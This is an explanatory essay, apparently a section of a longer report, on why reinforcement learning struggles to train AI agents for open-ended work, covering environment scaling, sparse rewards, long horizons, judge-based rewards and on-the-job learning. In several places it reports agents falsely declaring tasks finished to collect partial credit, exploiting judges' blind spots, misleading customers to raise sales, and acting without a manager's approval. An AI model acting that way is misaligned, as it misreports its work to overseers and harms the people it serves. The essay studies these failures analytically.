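- *Agent-World* reports that the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no generated environments to 38.5% with all 1,978, and that gains were smaller after the first 500.
- *EnvFactory* (2026) found a larger gain from going from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. The last step was also smaller, so this is only weak evidence of diminishing returns.
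- *CUA-Gym* compared 10 imitation websites with 80 while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed, and the additional variety brought a modest improvement.
- Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained agents on environments that they had to perceive through images. Success in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

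Part of the reason for the last result is that Zhu and colleagues kept the total computing fixed, so the agent got less practice in each environment as the number of environments grew. But they also found that training that improved the agent in one environment could make it worse in another. A single agent trained on a mixture of environments did 10.7% worse than separately trained specialists, but only 1.3% worse when the researchers described the same environments in text instead of images. A set of 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities with little conflict, worked better than the full pool of 200.

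*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers should add environments with new rules instead of more tasks inside existing ones, since only new rules give an agent practice at adapting to rules it does not know. The same reasoning led DeepMind to train AdA. The experiments of 2026 broadly support this reasoning, but none shows a sudden jump. Mechanize could fairly answer that the experiments used mostly small models and far less than 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

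Open-ended work also differs from all these environments in ways that adding more environments may not fix. For example, a real client may want something different partway through a project, but the traveller in ThinkingBox never changes their mind about the room.

### Learning from little experience

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it. He expects a second student, who also does well after practising for only 100 hours, to have the better career. A new employee is closer to the second student, because a firm can offer only a few examples of its way of working.

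The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in 2025 why RL needs so much practice. In pretraining, the model gets a correction after every token it predicts. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it gets one result at the end of an attempt. If the chance of success is p, this result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information,

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. One of Surge AI's office tasks takes 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. An attempt of 100,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.00001 bits per token. If each token of ordinary text taught the model one bit, pretraining would provide 100,000 times as much. Ord estimates that the shift to RL reduces the information available per unit of computing by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

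A bit of information about whether the agent succeeded may be much more useful than a bit about an author's choice of adjective, so RL is not necessarily a million times less worthwhile. Patel even sees an advantage in how little information RL provides, since RL changes only what affects the outcome and leaves most of the model's other knowledge alone. But getting so little information from each attempt does explain why RL works best where attempts take little time and compute.

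One remedy is to give partial credit. When Surge AI rewarded its agent for the fraction of requirements it met, the share of training tasks that produced any reward rose from 16.8% to 82.7%. But when Yao and colleagues trained an agent with partial credit on environments they had not yet filtered, it apparently learned to do some of the work and then declare the task finished. Its training scores rose while its scores on outside tests fell. The problem was much smaller when the agent had first imitated a wider range of examples.

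Optimists accept that training is inefficient but doubt that it matters, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. The user needs the model to learn quickly within a conversation, and more RL has been improving that ability. AdA, an early example, needed billions of training steps before it could learn a new rule in minutes.

### Long horizons

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent doing a market study chooses the right customers to interview on Monday but ruins the study with a spreadsheet error on Friday, training discourages the choice of customers as much as the error. Many attempts would average this out, but long attempts are expensive, and some jobs take months to produce a result.

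Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from a mistake completes 37% of 100-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks, so being able to recover is valuable. In most ThinkingBox failures, the agent did not recover after a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked.

Developers can add rewards for individual steps, as Yao and colleagues did with their penalty for repetition, or train on longer tasks. Longer training tasks would be unnecessary if practice on short tasks carried over to long ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a model may get worse when it handles longer texts in use than in training. Patel takes this as a hint that the practice does not carry over, though he admits that he may be reading too much into it. A project can also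 be long without requiring the agent to keep a long text in view, so the remark is weak evidence.

The optimists have a better argument here than on most other requirements, because the tasks that agents can finish have kept getting longer. In September 2025, Greenblatt noted that, by simple extrapolation, AI would complete half of month-long tasks within three years. He limited this to self-contained tasks that are easy to check, and expected real-world usefulness to lag.

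### Results no program can check

A program can check whether a refund went through, but not whether a legal memo gives good advice. Developers can have another language model judge such work against criteria written for each task. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on finance, law, consulting and operations tasks with rewards tailored to each task. The trained model outscored the model it started from on all six tests of professional work that the company tried, by an average of 4.1 points.

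These are a company's results for its own product, and the tests cover the same broad kind of work as the training. The results show that RL can work without a fully objective check, but not that clients would prefer the output. An agent can also learn to make mistakes that its judge misses. DeepSeek limited its use of judge-based rewards for this reason, and in Epoch AI's tests, models rated their own output above better work by people.

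David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, proposed a different remedy in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn from the measured consequences of their actions rather than from people's opinions of those actions. If a user wants to get fitter, for instance, the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and the system could adjust the combination over time based on how satisfied the user is.

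This would let an agent discover methods that a human judge would have marked down. But many consequences arrive late or have several causes. A firm's sales may rise because a competitor closed. An agent that raises this month's sales by misleading customers would also get a reward.

Optimists also hope that better methods of checking mathematical proofs will help outside mathematics. After OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, there were rumours that the company had made a large internal advance in verification. Greenblatt thought that such an advance might help with things like writing clear, well-organised code, but guessed that it would add less than three months of progress in software engineering.

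### Situations that cannot be replayed

Patel's main argument is that RL needs both an automatic check and the ability to make thousands of attempts from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but cannot send them all through Amazon's real checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Developers can solve this problem by copying the website. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained research agents on a simulated web search built from stored pages. These agents did as well on the live web as agents that had trained on it. In one comparison, simulation cut the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52 and the wait per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. Patel expected computer use to improve rapidly once AI could build good copies of common programs. Computer use has already improved a lot, judging by GPT-6 Astra's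 results on OSWorld 2.0.

Nobody can copy an election, a court case or a new business in this way. Each happens once, other people react to what the agent does, and the result may take years. If an agent wins a case, a developer cannot rerun it with a different opening statement to find out whether the statement mattered.

Patel considers a remedy he calls dreaming, in which the agent builds its own simulation of its situation and practises there. After a month of working for a restaurant, an agent might write a program that imitates the customers, try thousands of menus and prices in it, and update its weights according to what worked. The agent would then get a lot of practice from a few real observations.

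Patel's precedent is EfficientZero, an RL system that played dozens of imagined games for every step in a real Atari game. He thinks it would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours with an unfamiliar game. *DR Tulu 2* also shows that practice in a simulation can carry over to the real environment. But an Atari game has fixed rules, and stored web pages are real data. A simulated restaurant would contain the agent's guesses about why people order what they do, and practice would make the agent better at exploiting any mistakes in those guesses. Patel calls the idea much more speculative than his other proposals.

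Optimists answer that an agent need not rehearse the exact situation. People start businesses without first practising on a thousand copies. They use general skills and adapt as they go. If RL in enough environments teaches those skills, the agent could do the same within a single session. Patel considers this an open question, and asks whether such an agent could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race than Johnson could have come up with himself.

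### Lasting learning on the job

New employees often take months to become useful, because they have to learn whom to ask, which rules people really follow and what usually goes wrong. A language model can learn such things during a session, but its weights normally stay the same, so it loses them when the session ends unless someone saves them as notes. Silver and Sutton argue that agents should instead learn from a single stream of experience that lasts months or years.

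Some optimists think a model could keep its first six months at a firm in its context, the text it can draw on while it works, but the memory required makes this difficult. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. At that rate, an hour of video, which is about a million tokens, would take up about 320 gigabytes. Newer designs store this information more compactly, and Patel does not think architecture is the main obstacle. But he also thinks that people learn by compressing experience into a few insights, and that this helps them generalise.

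Some products already update their models' weights using data from their users. The programming tool Cursor trains its model on which suggested edits people accept, using over 400 million requests a day. But this training pools data from all users, so it doesn't help a firm that wants an agent to learn its particular way of working.

On-policy self-distillation is a proposal for turning what a model learned in one session into a lasting change. It works like this:

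1. The model works at a firm for a week and accumulates a long record in its context.
2. Developers use two copies. The teacher has the week's record in its context, and the student does not.
3. The student attempts a task. At each token, a program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's, given everything the student has written so far.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

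Suppose the firm requires a second signature on large invoices. The teacher has seen this rule and gives a 90% probability to asking for the signature, while the student gives it 5%. Training raises the student's probability until it asks for the signature without having the record. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts, so training corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

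The method needs no program to check the result, and it gives feedback on every token instead of once per attempt. It also avoids training the model to recite the week's events, most of which will never matter again. One known problem is that after the student makes a mistake, the teacher is commenting on a path it would never have taken. A proposed fix is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the first error onwards.

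Patel bases this argument on how the method works, not on trials in real jobs. Some indirect evidence suggests that a model can keep learning without losing what it knew. When Xi and colleagues trained agents in several environments one after another, the agents learned the new ones and forgot little about the earlier ones. But they had plenty of repeatable practice in each environment, which a job does not offer.

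Self-distillation also passes on the teacher's wrong conclusions. In Patel's forecast for 2027, the user rates a week of work with a thumbs up or down, and the model learns from the weeks the user liked. But the traveller in ThinkingBox would probably have given a thumbs up to the agent that changed his room without the manager's approval.
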